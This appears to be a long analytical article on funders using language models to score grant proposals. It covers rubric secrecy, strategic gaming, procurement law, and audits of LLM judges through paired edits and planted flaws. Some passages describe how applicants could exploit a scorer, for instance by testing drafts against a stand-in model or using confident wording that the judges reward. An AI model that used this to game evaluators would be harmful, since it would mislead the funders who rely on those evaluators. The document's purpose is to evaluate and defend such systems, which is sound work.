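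Helping weak writers catch up improves the score in the table because style there is unrelated to merit. On Freelancer.com the two were related, and in that case the same help can make the score worse. Suppose the score includes its original noise, with a variance of 0.48. If style is unrelated to merit, giving everyone identical polish raises the score's correlation with merit from 0.40 to 0.50. If style and merit correlate at 0.5, the same change lowers it from 0.63 to 0.50, because the funder loses the information that style gave about merit.

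## Does keeping the rubric secret help?

Bicakci argues that a funder should keep the criteria and how the model tends to score at least partly hidden, because applicants who know them can tune a proposal to the scorer instead of improving the research. In the secure-hardware design, the model and the rubric never leave the enclave, so applicants can't observe the model to exploit it systematically. They can still compare funded proposals with rejected ones and infer what scores well. Bicakci expects random variation in the scores and the diversity of the rubric to limit this.

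Relying on random variation conflicts with good scoring. Funders average repeated runs to remove noise, and the steadier the scores are, the fewer examples an applicant needs to work out what raises them. Under this design, applicants also receive a report of their scores, which gives them more information than a yes or no.

### A hidden rubric can still be wrong

Keeping a rubric secret changes only how applicants respond to it. Proposal B beats proposal A by 4.10 to 3.65 whether or not the teams have seen the weights. A scorer that mostly rewards style does so even if no applicant tailors a proposal to it.

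Keeping the rubric secret also hides it from the people most likely to notice its faults. A's team could complain about the weight on feasibility only because it knew the weight. A historian would immediately notice that a criterion requires a control group, but the laboratory scientists who wrote it might not.

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers act on the public's behalf but can use secrecy to hide careless or biased design, so regulators should not accept warnings about gaming without scrutiny. In New York City, for example, school places depend on priority rules and random lottery numbers. Officials keep the process secret from parents partly because they fear gaming, although no parent can change a random number.

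Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking for inconsistency between an organization's stated reason for secrecy and its behavior. Gaming lets undeserving cases through, so if a funder's scorer already passes many weak proposals and the funder has done little about it, fear of gaming is probably not its real reason for secrecy.

### Stand-in scorers and leaks

Thelwall and colleagues built their UKRI scorer from published criteria and downloadable models. An applicant could do the same and use the result as a stand-in for the funder's scorer.

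A stand-in can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Suppose a team writes ten versions of a proposal and submits the one with the highest stand-in score. If the scores follow bell curves, the average gain on the funder's scorer, in standard deviations of the differences between versions, is

gain = 1.54 × correlation between the two scorers

A perfect copy would gain the team 1.54, and a stand-in with a correlation of 0.5 would gain it 0.77. The likely correlation is uncertain. Small models scoring the Swedish fellowship applications had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another, which would still give a gain of 0.52. But that correlation was measured across different proposals rather than versions of the same one.

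In the earlier experiments on medical answers, stronger models rejected many of the points that a weak judge had awarded, so tricks that exploit one model's mistakes may not work on another. Exploiting gaps in the rubric itself worked on the stronger models too. This suggests that a stand-in for the real scorer, built from published criteria, would help applicants exploit faults in those criteria whichever model the funder uses.

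Secret rules can also leak. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system with a secret formula. Volunteers tried to reconstruct the formula from data that the public donated. In a grant competition, a former official or panel member might pass on the rubric. If the funder had published the rubric's hash, anyone could confirm that the leaked copy was genuine.

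### Who learns the hidden rule?

Ghalme and colleagues studied what happens when people know a hidden rule only roughly. In one of their simulations, a decision-maker wants to approve everyone whose true score is above zero, but applicants can profitably inflate their scores by up to 2 points, so the decision-maker sets the passing score at 2. If the passing score is public, everyone with a true score between 0 and 2 inflates it to exactly 2 and passes, and nobody below 0 gains by trying.

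Now suppose the bar is secret and applicants think it is 1.9. Those with true scores between 0 and 1.9 inflate them to 1.9 and fail. Those between 1.9 and 2 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. If true scores follow a standard normal distribution, this error of 0.1 excludes about 48% of the population, all of them qualified. Guessing too high excludes far fewer people. If applicants think the bar is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1, about 4%, wrongly give up.

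Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule public

In the simulation, the loss from keeping the rule secret was about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past results. It was still about 30 points after 100 results, even though applicants' estimates of the rule were almost exact by then.

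The researchers also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a lending website. Keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants learned from few examples, and by about 4 when they learned from 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants missed a loan they would have got under a public rule. In another test, simulated applicants learned from their contacts on the site. One applicant would have qualified on her true details, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and lost the loan.

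These figures assume that the lender sets its threshold as if applicants could see the rule. A lender that knew what applicants believed could adjust for it, and in some cases the price of opacity is negative. A grant competition with a fixed number of awards also differs, because the ranking may not change if every team misjudges the rubric in the same way.

The ranking changes when some applicants know more about the rubric than others. A large university can study thousands of its own funded and rejected proposals, while a first-time applicant at a small college may have one rejection letter. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research in which people learn a hidden scoring rule from others like themselves, and groups with less access to past scores get unfair results.

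If only half the applicants have worked out the rubric, scores could become a poorer guide to merit, as they did in the earlier example when only a random half gained polish. Publishing the rubric would narrow the gap between those who know it and those who don't, but might not close it, because Cofone and Strandburg warn that groups with more money may also make better use of what a decision-maker discloses.

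### What procurement law requires

Public bodies often have to announce the criteria they use to buy goods or services. For US federal contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* (2026) requires the call for bids to state every factor and significant subfactor that will affect the award, and their relative importance. The buyer may keep the rating method private and doesn't always have to give percentages, but one agency's supplementary rule, *Evaluation factors*, requires it to state any numerical weights it uses. The Department of Energy's *Establishing Evaluation Criteria* (2017) treats writing proposals to fit the criteria as a normal part of bidding.

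The US government is rewriting these rules. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the government has moved policies that no statute requires into guides outside the regulation. The duty to announce evaluation factors and their relative importance should survive because it comes from statute.

EU law is stricter about weights. *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires a public buyer to state the relative weight of each criterion unless price alone decides the award. The buyer may give a range instead of a single figure. If weighting is impossible for objective reasons, the buyer must list the criteria in decreasing order of importance.

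The European Commission proposed a replacement in September 2026. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* reports that quality would generally have to count for at least 30% of the decision, so part of the weighting would be public in any case. Legal 500's *EU Public Procurement Is Changing* (2026) gives 2029 or 2030 as the realistic start date for the new rules.

These rules cover contracts, in which a public body buys something. Grants, which finance work that someone else has proposed, usually come under separate rules that may impose similar duties. A funder therefore can't tell from procurement law alone whether it must publish its rubric.

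### Hiding only part of it

One compromise, following the US contract rules, is to publish the criteria and their relative importance but keep the rating method private. For an automated scorer, the rating method could include the model version and its instructions. Hiding these makes it harder for applicants to exploit a particular model's mistakes. The protection is weaker if confidentiality rules limit the funder to downloadable models, because applicants can test their drafts on the ones the funder is most likely to use.

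Hiding the weights can backfire. In the earlier example, time spent on design raises an applicant's score more than time spent polishing only if method has over 60% of the weight. If the funder gives method 70% but applicants expect 50%, they will polish the text, even though the actual weights reward better research.

Announcing a range for each weight, as EU law allows for contracts, leaves applicants less to guess. But if the ranges are wide enough, the funder can still decide the winner by choosing the exact weights afterwards. If it announced 30 to 50% for importance, 30% for method, 10 to 25% for feasibility and 10 to 15% for clarity, for example, it could make either A or B win. Publishing a hash of the exact weights before the deadline would prevent this.

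A funder could also change the criteria between rounds, so that old tricks stop working. Applicants would then aim at the rules they remember. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by

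1 ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people give more weight to older rules. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 10. This is a worst-case result, so the usual harm could be much smaller. Changing the criteria would also hurt honest applicants who had spent a year responding to the last round's feedback, and the funder would have to validate each new version.

Another option is to show everything to an independent auditor. Cofone and Strandburg suggest this where gaming is a real danger, and would show the public only the parts that applicants can't exploit. The auditor would have to judge the rubric itself, which none of the five checks in Bicakci's design involves. Even then, a single auditor is unlikely to know every applicant's field well enough to spot what the criteria miss.

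Cofone and Strandburg would also publish how outcomes differ between groups of people, which they think poses no risk of gaming. Bicakci is more cautious, because score statistics by type of institution or length of proposal might reveal the model's scoring tendencies. The risk depends on the statistic, since applicants can lengthen a proposal more easily than they can change institutions.

### When publication is safe

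Cofone and Strandburg think disclosure is often less harmful than decision-makers fear. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, concluded that people can game a decision-making algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about it. Their later paper sets out four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming:

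1. The proxy is a loose enough match for the intended quality to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost.
4. The change improves the score without improving the quality that the score is meant to capture.

Disclosing the rubric can also correct scoring errors. A team with a sound experiment might get a low mark for method because it left out its sample-size calculation. If the rubric is public, the team can add the calculation and get the mark its design deserves. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from making its algorithm public, even though users respond strategically.

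This optimism applies less well to scoring proposals than to many other decisions. A borrower can't change the length of their credit history overnight, but an applicant can use a language model to rewrite a proposal almost for free. Cofone and Strandburg also expect complex systems to resist gaming because people can't tell which changes would help, but applicants can remove much of that difficulty by testing changes on a stand-in scorer. They accept that keeping a measure secret is sometimes the best choice, when it would be too difficult or expensive to build a measure that is accurate, unbiased and hard to game.

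Publishing a rubric is safe when the easiest way to score well is to do better work. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires ten hours of volunteering in total, anyone who wants the job can qualify in a weekend, whereas few people without that devotion would volunteer ten hours a week for five years, even if they knew the rule.

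A criterion that gives points for including a risk plan fails this test, because a language model can write one in seconds. A criterion that requires a pilot result, with data and code that reviewers can check, comes closer to passing, because running the pilot is usually easier than faking convincing data. But it favours teams that can already afford a pilot, unless the funder pays for pilots.

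## How can a funder test whether its rubric measures merit?

A funder can test its rubric in several ways, from a day's discussion among experts to years of following the projects it funds. Each test is designed to detect a particular kind of error. The table gives rough costs for a competition with 200 applications, assuming that experts cost £25 an hour. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) paid that rate to the people who assessed human and machine reviews of British grant proposals for *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. Senior reviewers could easily cost several times more.

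| Test | What it needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the criteria to the funder's aim | Five experts for a day | £1,000 |
| Splitting the variation in scores | 2,250 automated scores | A few hundred pounds of computing |
| Paired edits | Three experts to check each of 400 edits, at 15 minutes an edit | £7,500 |
| Expert judgements without the rubric | Three experts to read each proposal, at two hours a proposal | £30,000 |
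| Following results | 20 extra awards by lot, and several years | £2 million in awards |

### Mapping the criteria to the aim

The funder first writes a definition of merit and divides it into parts. Experts then draw a grid with a row for each part and a column for each criterion, and mark the cells where the criterion would give credit for that part. An empty row shows a part of merit that the rubric underrepresents, while an empty column shows a criterion that rewards something other than merit and is a likely source of irrelevant variance.

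Suppose the funder of proposals A and B wants important results, a plan that will work, and lasting benefits for other researchers. The importance criterion covers the first goal, and the method and feasibility criteria cover the second. No criterion covers benefits for other researchers, so the experts would discover that A's public dataset earns no points before this gap caused A to lose. The clarity criterion matches none of the three goals, unless the funder counts a clear explanation as a benefit for other researchers.

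Reviewers' comments can help fill in the rows. Before choosing which weaknesses to test, Thorne and colleagues asked four experienced reviewers to score sections of real proposals and highlight the passages that influenced them. The reviewers objected to unexplained acronyms, claims of timeliness without evidence, and resources that did not match the planned work. A funder could check whether its rubric covers each of these objections.

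The grid covers the wording of the criteria but not how scorers use them. Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System* describes an audit of 34,869 evaluations by Innovate UK assessors. The audit found little sign of favouritism based on applicants' location, gender or other characteristics. But the assessors were in effect making a single judgement and recording it under all ten of the agency's criteria, and a grid could have looked complete without showing this.

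When that happens, there is little point in arguing about weights. If ten criteria have equal spreads and every pair correlates at 0.7, a single common factor accounts for 73% of the variation in the marks. Doubling the weights on five of the criteria would produce totals that correlate at 0.998 with the old ones.

### Splitting the variation in scores

Generalizability theory is a method for dividing the variation in scores among its sources. Nagl lists the grader, the run and the occasion as separate sources of error. For an automated scorer, the main sources are the run, the model and the version of the rubric. A funder could score 50 proposals with three models and three versions of the rubric that are meant to be equivalent, running each combination five times, for a total of 2,250 scores.

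If one model is harsher than another on every proposal, the ranking stays the same, so that difference can be left out. Suppose the remaining variation divides like this:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between proposals that appear with every model and version | 0.30 |
| Models favouring different proposals | 0.20 |
| Rubric versions favouring different proposals | 0.15 |
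| Chance differences between runs | 0.35 |

Averaging reduces each source of error in proportion to how many examples of it the average includes:

generalizability = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20/models + 0.15/versions + 0.35/scores)

A single score has a reliability of 0.30. Nine runs of one model with one version of the rubric raise it to 0.44, while one run of each of the nine combinations of model and version raises it to 0.66. A funder that only reran its usual scorer nine times would calculate a reliability of 0.94 instead of 0.44, because the quirks of that model and version recur on every run.

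Versions with different weights need separate treatment. They represent different aims, so the funder should choose between them rather than average them.

Thorne and colleagues compared three scoring systems on six real proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, and on edited copies of them. All three used a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B. When the model read a whole proposal at once, only 14% of the variance in its scores came from differences between the texts. The figure was 11% when the model played five reviewers with different outlooks and merged their reviews, a method that took far more computing. The figure was 50% when the model reviewed groups of sections separately.

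A score can vary little and still be invalid, because the 0.30 in the example includes everything stable about a proposal, such as its prose style. To find out which features affect the stable part of a score, the funder has to change the proposals and score them again.

### Paired edits

In this test the funder makes two edited copies of each proposal. One changes the style but not the project, so the score should hold. The other adds a real flaw, so the score should fall. Chen and colleagues define a measure for each:

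invariance = share of harmless edits after which the scorer's verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the scorer's verdict also changes

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion and has little to do with the edit's size. Changing "some" to "all" can make a sound claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave the claim unchanged. A more casual tone should not affect a mark for method, but it might rightly affect one for presentation.

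A single number cannot replace invariance and sensitivity. A scorer that gives every proposal a 4 has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and a scorer that changes its score after every edit has the reverse. Both average 0.5, though neither is useful. The harmonic mean is 0 for both, because it is low whenever either figure is low, but it cannot distinguish a scorer with an invariance of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.32 from one with those figures reversed. The first misses most flaws and the second changes its score after most harmless edits, so they need different repairs.

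Chen and colleagues also prove that neither figure limits the other. A funder could therefore show that its scorer is unaffected by length, formatting and every other known distraction, and still have no evidence that it responds to a bad experiment.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues measured both figures for seven language models in four domains. The models judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for instance by extending it to a larger population. Others made it more certain by removing a "may" or a stated condition. The harmless edits changed the format, register or order of clauses.

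Different families of models wrote the edits, checked them and judged the results, but people's labels determined which edits were kept. Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. On average, two annotators agreed 85% of the time. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators saw its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%.

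These checks showed that the program that padded sentences had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In an early batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought that about two thirds had changed the claim. A filter removed most of these phrases, but the annotators still disagreed about whether added detail changes a claim, so the researchers excluded both types of edit that lengthened sentences.

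To compare the judges fairly, the researchers collected graded scores from each one and set the cut between verdicts so that its invariance, the share of harmless edits that left its verdict unchanged, was at least 0.90. On average, the judges had an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity, the share of edits that should have mattered and did change the verdict, of 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest sensitivity, at 0.093, and tied for the highest invariance, at 0.979.

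The judges responded to 38% of the edits that widened a claim but only 26% of those that made it more certain. An applicant could therefore often change "our pilot suggests" to "our pilot shows" without being penalized.

These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and the best current ones would probably do better. The sensitivity figure is also a lower bound, because annotators may have misread some edits and a judge's score may have changed without crossing the cutoff. The invariance figure is an upper bound, because only three types of harmless edit passed the checks.

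### An audit of 200 proposals

Suppose the funder of A and B takes 200 old proposals, with the applicants' permission. It makes two copies of each, one restyled and one with a fatal design flaw, such as a missing comparison group that the conclusion depends on. Experts confirm that the restyling leaves the substance unchanged and that each added flaw is fatal. The funder scores all 600 versions ten times each and averages the results. It counts a score as moved if the average total differs from the original's by at least half a point, though for the flawed copies only a drop counts.

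| Edited copy | Score holds | Score moves |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled | 190 | 10 |
| Fatal flaw added | 136 | 64 |

The scorer's invariance is 190 ÷ 200, or 0.95, and its sensitivity is 64 ÷ 200, or 0.32. It misses 136 of the 200 flaws, or about two in three, but a funder that tested only restyling would conclude that it was dependable. The sample is large enough to be sure that sensitivity is low, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 39%.

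Some of the 64 falls in score may be due to chance. If 5% of scores would have fallen anyway, the true detection rate d satisfies 0.32 = d + 0.05 × (1 − d), so d is about 0.28, or 57 flaws.

Missing a flaw can change which proposal wins. If B's experiment could not work, its method mark should drop from 4 to 1, which lowers its total from 4.10 to 3.20, below A's 3.65. A scorer that misses the flaw would still rank B above A.

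A funder can use the marks on each criterion to find what needs fixing. Suppose the method mark fell for 100 of the flawed copies, but the total fell by half a point for only 64 of them. In the other 36, the scorer responded to the flaw but took only one mark off method, which has a weight of 0.30 in the total. The funder could require the scorer to give the lowest method mark for any fatal flaw. In the 100 cases where the method mark did not fall, new weights would not help, and the funder needs a better model or better instructions.

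Counting smaller changes would raise the scorer's measured sensitivity without making it better at telling flaws from restyling. With a threshold of 0.2 points, perhaps 104 of the flawed copies would count as moved, but only 150 of the restyled copies would count as unchanged. Sensitivity would rise to 0.52 and invariance would fall to 0.75. The share of scores that move would still be 27 percentage points higher after a flaw than after restyling.

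The funder should therefore fix the threshold before the audit and compare scorers at the same level of invariance. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026), which tested measures of review quality on 4,044 rewrites, also distinguishes statistically detectable shifts from those large enough to matter. For a funder, a shift matters if it could move a typical proposal across the cut-off.

The same method can test for missing criteria. If the funder deletes the public dataset from A, the total will stay at 3.65, even though the project is now worse by the funder's own definition of merit.

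### How many flaws do models find?

The evidence from real grant proposals is discouraging but limited. Thorne and colleagues planted 42 kinds of weakness in their six proposals or in the calls they answered. The three review systems identified the planted weakness about 21% of the time overall, and the best of them did so 29% of the time. They did best on mismatches between the proposal and the call (41%) and worst on unclear writing (6%). The systems never flagged missing explanations of acronyms, probably because a language model can work out the meaning without them. The study used one small model, and these figures measure how often the reviews mentioned a weakness, not whether it lowered the score.

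Stronger models do much better in an easier format. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and planted a flaw in a copy of each, typically by changing 2% of the text. A model saw both versions, in both orders, and got credit only if it chose the sound one both times. Guessing would earn credit 25% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 earned it on 78% of 1,858 pairs.

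It is unclear how that figure would translate to scoring. Comparing two nearly identical designs draws attention to the flaw, whereas a scorer sees one proposal alone. On the other hand, the researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, and their human check suggested that about 14% of the remaining pairs were invalid. Models sometimes chose the flawed design because it looked more specific, transparent or conventional, which is worrying for a funder because a rubric might reward all of these qualities.

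Results for finished papers vary widely:

- Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, broke the logic of 133 papers and made harmless edits to the same papers. None of the systems they tested, all now old, reacted significantly more to the broken logic.
- *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers from that collection, and its best system found 27% of the errors.
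- In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57 to 73% of subtle errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The weakest found under 5% of even the obvious ones.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30.

Together, the systems that Litvak tested caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them deletions of information. Those misses matter because proposals often fail for what they leave out, such as a plan for recruiting participants. Combining several systems may help, but it could also produce more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. Because the results vary so widely, a funder has to audit its own scorer instead of relying on someone else's figure.

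### Is confidence a matter of style?

In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote each of 504 AI conference submissions in several styles, and six other models reviewed the rewritten versions. Versions with vocabulary typical of native and non-native English writers scored about the same. But confident versions beat hesitant ones between 1.3 and 7 times as often as they lost to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hesitant one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

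Comparing how often decisions change in each direction separates bias from noise. For 22% of the papers, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted either the native or the non-native version but not both. It favored each version about equally often (11.1% and 10.9%), and its scores varied a lot when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, so the changes were probably due to chance.

Of the six models, Sonnet 4.6 favored confident wording the most. It also agreed best with the human reviewers, scoring 0.88 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.84 between humans. A funder that chose its scorer by agreement alone would have picked the model that most favored confident wording.

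Confident wording may not be only a matter of style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues designed their rewrites to leave the content unchanged, but in 83% of cases, most annotators in the study by Chen and colleagues thought that removing a hedge made a claim stronger. If extra hedges express real doubt, a lower score for the hesitant version may be fair. But two of the six models also scored the confident versions significantly higher than the original papers. That is wrong on either view, because the score should have stayed the same if only the style changed, and fallen if the claims now exceeded the evidence. Before it runs an audit, a funder needs to decide whether to classify such edits as changes to style or content.

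The researchers also checked that their test could find a bias when one existed. They told three of the models to give substantial weight to style and presentation, and all three then clearly preferred the native-sounding versions. A funder could likewise run its audit on a deliberately biased copy of its scorer. If the audit misses that bias, then finding no bias in the real scorer is only weak evidence that it has none.

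### Asking experts without the rubric

Paired edits can detect only the faults that someone thought to insert, and they do not show whether the rubric ranks sound proposals sensibly. A funder can test that ranking by having experts judge whole proposals against the funder's aim, without seeing the rubric or the automated scores. In the experiments on medical answers, model judges working without the rubric found a decline that the rubric scores did not show.

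The funder needs several experts for each proposal, because one expert's disagreement with the rubric is weak evidence. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each answer on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average. Comparing proposals in pairs may help. Nagl describes a study of legal answers written at three levels of quality, in which pairwise comparisons recovered the right order better than rubric scores did.

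The disagreements are more useful than the overall correlation. The funder could take the 20 proposals that the rubric ranks furthest above the experts' ranking and the 20 it ranks furthest below, and ask new experts to judge them without seeing any earlier scores. Some gaps will disappear, because the largest ones are partly luck. For the rest, the experts explain their reasons, which may lead to different actions:

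| Explanation for the gap | What the funder should do |
|---|---|
| The rubric leaves out something valuable | Add a criterion |
| The rubric rewards polish or another irrelevant feature | Change the criterion or the scorer |
| The scorer found a flaw that the experts missed | Keep the rubric as it is |
| The experts want different things from the research | Define merit more clearly |

The new experts should also read some proposals on which the rubric and the first experts agreed, because a bias shared by both would not produce a disagreement.

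Written reviews can help explain a difference in scores. Thorne and colleagues broke human and machine reviews into 500 separate claims and found that only about 2% contradicted another review. The human and machine reviews often differed on what was important rather than on the facts. For example, the machine reviews tended to include compliance details, such as data-protection rules, where human reviewers wrote only that the ethics section was adequate.

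Experts' overall judgements are also proxies for merit, and may penalise novelty as reviewers at the US medical school did. If experts and the rubric disagree, either could be wrong, so a funder can use the test only to find where to look for problems. This limitation matters less with paired edits, because the experts answer a narrower question, such as whether an experiment can support its conclusion without a comparison group. They can still be wrong, but their taste in research has less influence on the answer.

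### Following projects chosen by lot

The most direct test is to see how projects turn out. A funder that follows only its winners sees a restricted range of scores and never learns what it missed. It can reduce both problems by funding a few projects from below the cut-off. It should choose them by lot, because officials would pick the most promising ones and make low-scoring proposals look better than they usually are.

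Suppose the funder makes 20 awards in the usual way and picks another 20 at random from the 180 remaining applications. Each of the 180 has a one in nine chance of being picked, so the analysis counts each lottery project nine times to represent all 180. The funder chooses the measure of success before it sees any results. It could exclude unsafe proposals from the lottery, but the findings would then not apply to them.

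At £100,000 each, the extra awards cost £2 million. That money still pays for research, so the funder loses only the difference in merit between those projects and the ones it would otherwise have supported. The worse the rubric is at finding merit, the smaller that loss is.

Time and sample size are bigger obstacles. With 40 projects, the funder has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between scores and results only if the true correlation is about 0.43 or higher. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with the same reliability would take nearly 200 projects, or five such rounds, and somewhat more once the analysis allows for the unequal chances.

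Existing lotteries could provide some of this evidence. NERC (2025), the UKRI council for environmental science, analysed how partial randomisation affected award rates for different groups of applicants, which is a question about fairness. To test its scoring, the council would also have to compare the lottery winners' scores with the results of their projects. Most partial lotteries draw only from a middle band, so even this comparison would leave out the proposals that reviewers ranked lowest.

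### What the current trials would need to add

UKRI plans to start its work on AI-assisted assessment with a retrospective trial, run with the UK Metascience Unit. It will compare the conclusions AI would have reached on past applications with the decisions people made. This measures agreement with past decisions, so an AI system would score lower for correcting a mistake than for repeating it.

Even the agreement figure could be misleading. Suppose UKRI had funded 200 of 1,000 applications and the AI also picked 200, including 110 of those UKRI funded. The two would agree on 820 of the 1,000 decisions, or 82%, although the AI would have replaced 90 of the 200 winners. Picking 200 applications at random would give 68% agreement on average.

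To learn about merit, UKRI could ask new experts to compare the 90 applications that only the AI chose with the 90 that only the old process chose, without telling them which is which. It could also plant flaws in some of the old applications, which would take fairly little work because it already has the texts. For older competitions, it could check the results of the funded projects and look for rejected projects that were funded elsewhere. UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031, and a fast system that repeats past decisions would help with that whether or not those decisions were good.

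Stanford Impact Labs went beyond a retrospective comparison by using an AI system during its 2025–26 competition. The funder receives more than 70 letters of interest a year, and generalist reviewers shortlist about 15. Alongside the usual review, the AI system made more than 1,000 head-to-head comparisons of the letters. The funder then showed the AI's reports to the main decision-makers before they settled the final shortlist. The reports included points reviewers had not mentioned and influenced some decisions on marginal proposals.

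This shows that the reports could change decisions, but not that the changes were improvements. The funder acknowledges that it is hard to tell bias from better judgement, and that the system might affect some fields or methods more than others. The funder could learn more by giving decision-makers reports on a random half of the marginal proposals and recording their choices before and after reading them. Following the projects would take longer because each competition has so few winners.

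Paired edits would be affordable, since a full run costs about $200. The funder would need to limit the edits to a few letters at a time, because a tournament compares the letters with each other, and adding similar flaws to all of them might leave the ranking unchanged.

CRANE, a British network, may accidentally produce a useful comparison of AI and human judgments. AI removed half of the applications to a cyber-security competition before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported in October. People will therefore judge proposals that the AI rejected, which rarely happens once a system is in use. The comparison will be most useful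 if the reviewers do not know which applications the AI removed, and if CRANE publishes how many of those they would have funded.

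## Can a machine write the rubric, and who answers for it?

When a test exposes a fault in a rubric, the criteria have to be rewritten, and a language model can draft new ones in minutes. Bicakci assigns rubric design to people because it lies outside the technical trust boundary. That is a weak reason by itself, since secure hardware can't establish that a rubric is valid even if a person wrote it. There are better arguments for human responsibility, but they allow machines to do more of the work than "rubric design stays with people" suggests.

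### Why the decision belongs to people

Deciding what counts as merit is a value judgment that data can inform but not settle, however good the estimates are. Suppose funders knew for certain that project A had a 30% chance of producing a benefit worth 10 units, and project B had a 90% chance of producing one worth 3. A funder that wants the largest average benefit would pick A, because its expected benefit is 3.0 units and B's is 2.7. A funder that must show its donors a result next year would pick B, because it is three times as likely to produce any benefit.

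Facts still affect what a funder gives up by making a choice. A funder with ten awards could spend them all on projects like A. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so this funder can take more risk than one with a single award. A similar question arises with the two imagined projects on AI-driven news systems in Trattner and LaRosa's essay. Evidence can show that the project on the small language will take longer, but how much delay to accept in order to end that language's neglect depends on the funder's priorities.

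A model could estimate a funder's priorities from its past decisions. The result would describe how earlier panels judged proposals, including any penalty for novelty, and someone would still have to decide whether the funder wants to keep judging proposals that way.

Another argument starts from Kane's view that validity is a property of a particular use of the scores. A company selling an automated scorer might show that it ranks proposals much as experts do. If a funder then uses the scorer to reject half the applications unread, the company's evidence doesn't cover that use. The funder is responsible for justifying it, because the funder chose to use the scores that way.

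Finally, a rejected applicant needs someone who can explain the decision and change the rule if the explanation is bad. Language models write fluent explanations, but those explanations may have played no part in the decision. srednja.hr reports that the complaints commission of Croatia's science foundation suspected reviewers of using AI to write reviews that fitted a score they had already chosen. An applicant could refute every sentence of such a review without addressing the real reason for the score.

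These arguments require people to choose the aim, defend the use and answer complaints, but they don't require people to word the criteria.

### Machines that draft criteria

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested whether a language model could reconstruct rubrics written by senior professionals. The tasks came from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a company signs a major deal. One task asked for a memo on a proposed supplier contract, based on eight documents. The experts' rubric for that memo had 73 criteria, one of which required the summary to give the contract's total value of $43.2 million.

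The researchers developed their system on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, for which they gave it the instructions and documents but not the experts' rubrics. The system looked for criteria in five ways: it searched freely, went through contracts provision by provision, followed the same company or person across documents, started from stated facts, and finally added missing detail to earlier drafts. For example, if the text mentioned seven bonus awards but a schedule listed six, the system could draft a criterion requiring the memo to point out the mismatch.

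The resulting pool covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Adding a new kind of search raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while running more of the same searches added at most 1.5.

Such a pool is too long to use as a rubric, so a program ranked the candidates. Its top 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. A different 60 from the same pool would have covered the full 87.6%, but the researchers could find them only by looking at the experts' rubrics. The model had generated most of the experts' criteria, but the program failed to select many of them.

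The program ranked a criterion highly if it closely resembled its five nearest neighbours in the pool. Ideas that the model repeated often therefore ranked high, along with their near-duplicates, and a rare but important one could rank low. A funder using this method might get a dozen versions of "the plan is clear and realistic" and lose the only criterion about data that other researchers could use, the one proposal A needed.

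This ranking rule was crude, and a strong model asked directly which criteria matter most might do better. The test covered only four tasks, and the model that drafted the criteria also judged whether they matched the experts'. Because the experts' rubrics were the standard, a useful criterion that the experts had overlooked was scored as a wrong choice. Even so, the gap of nearly 53 points is large. Choosing criteria should also be harder for a research funder than for a lawyer, because professionals agree more closely on what a contract review must contain than on what makes research worth funding.

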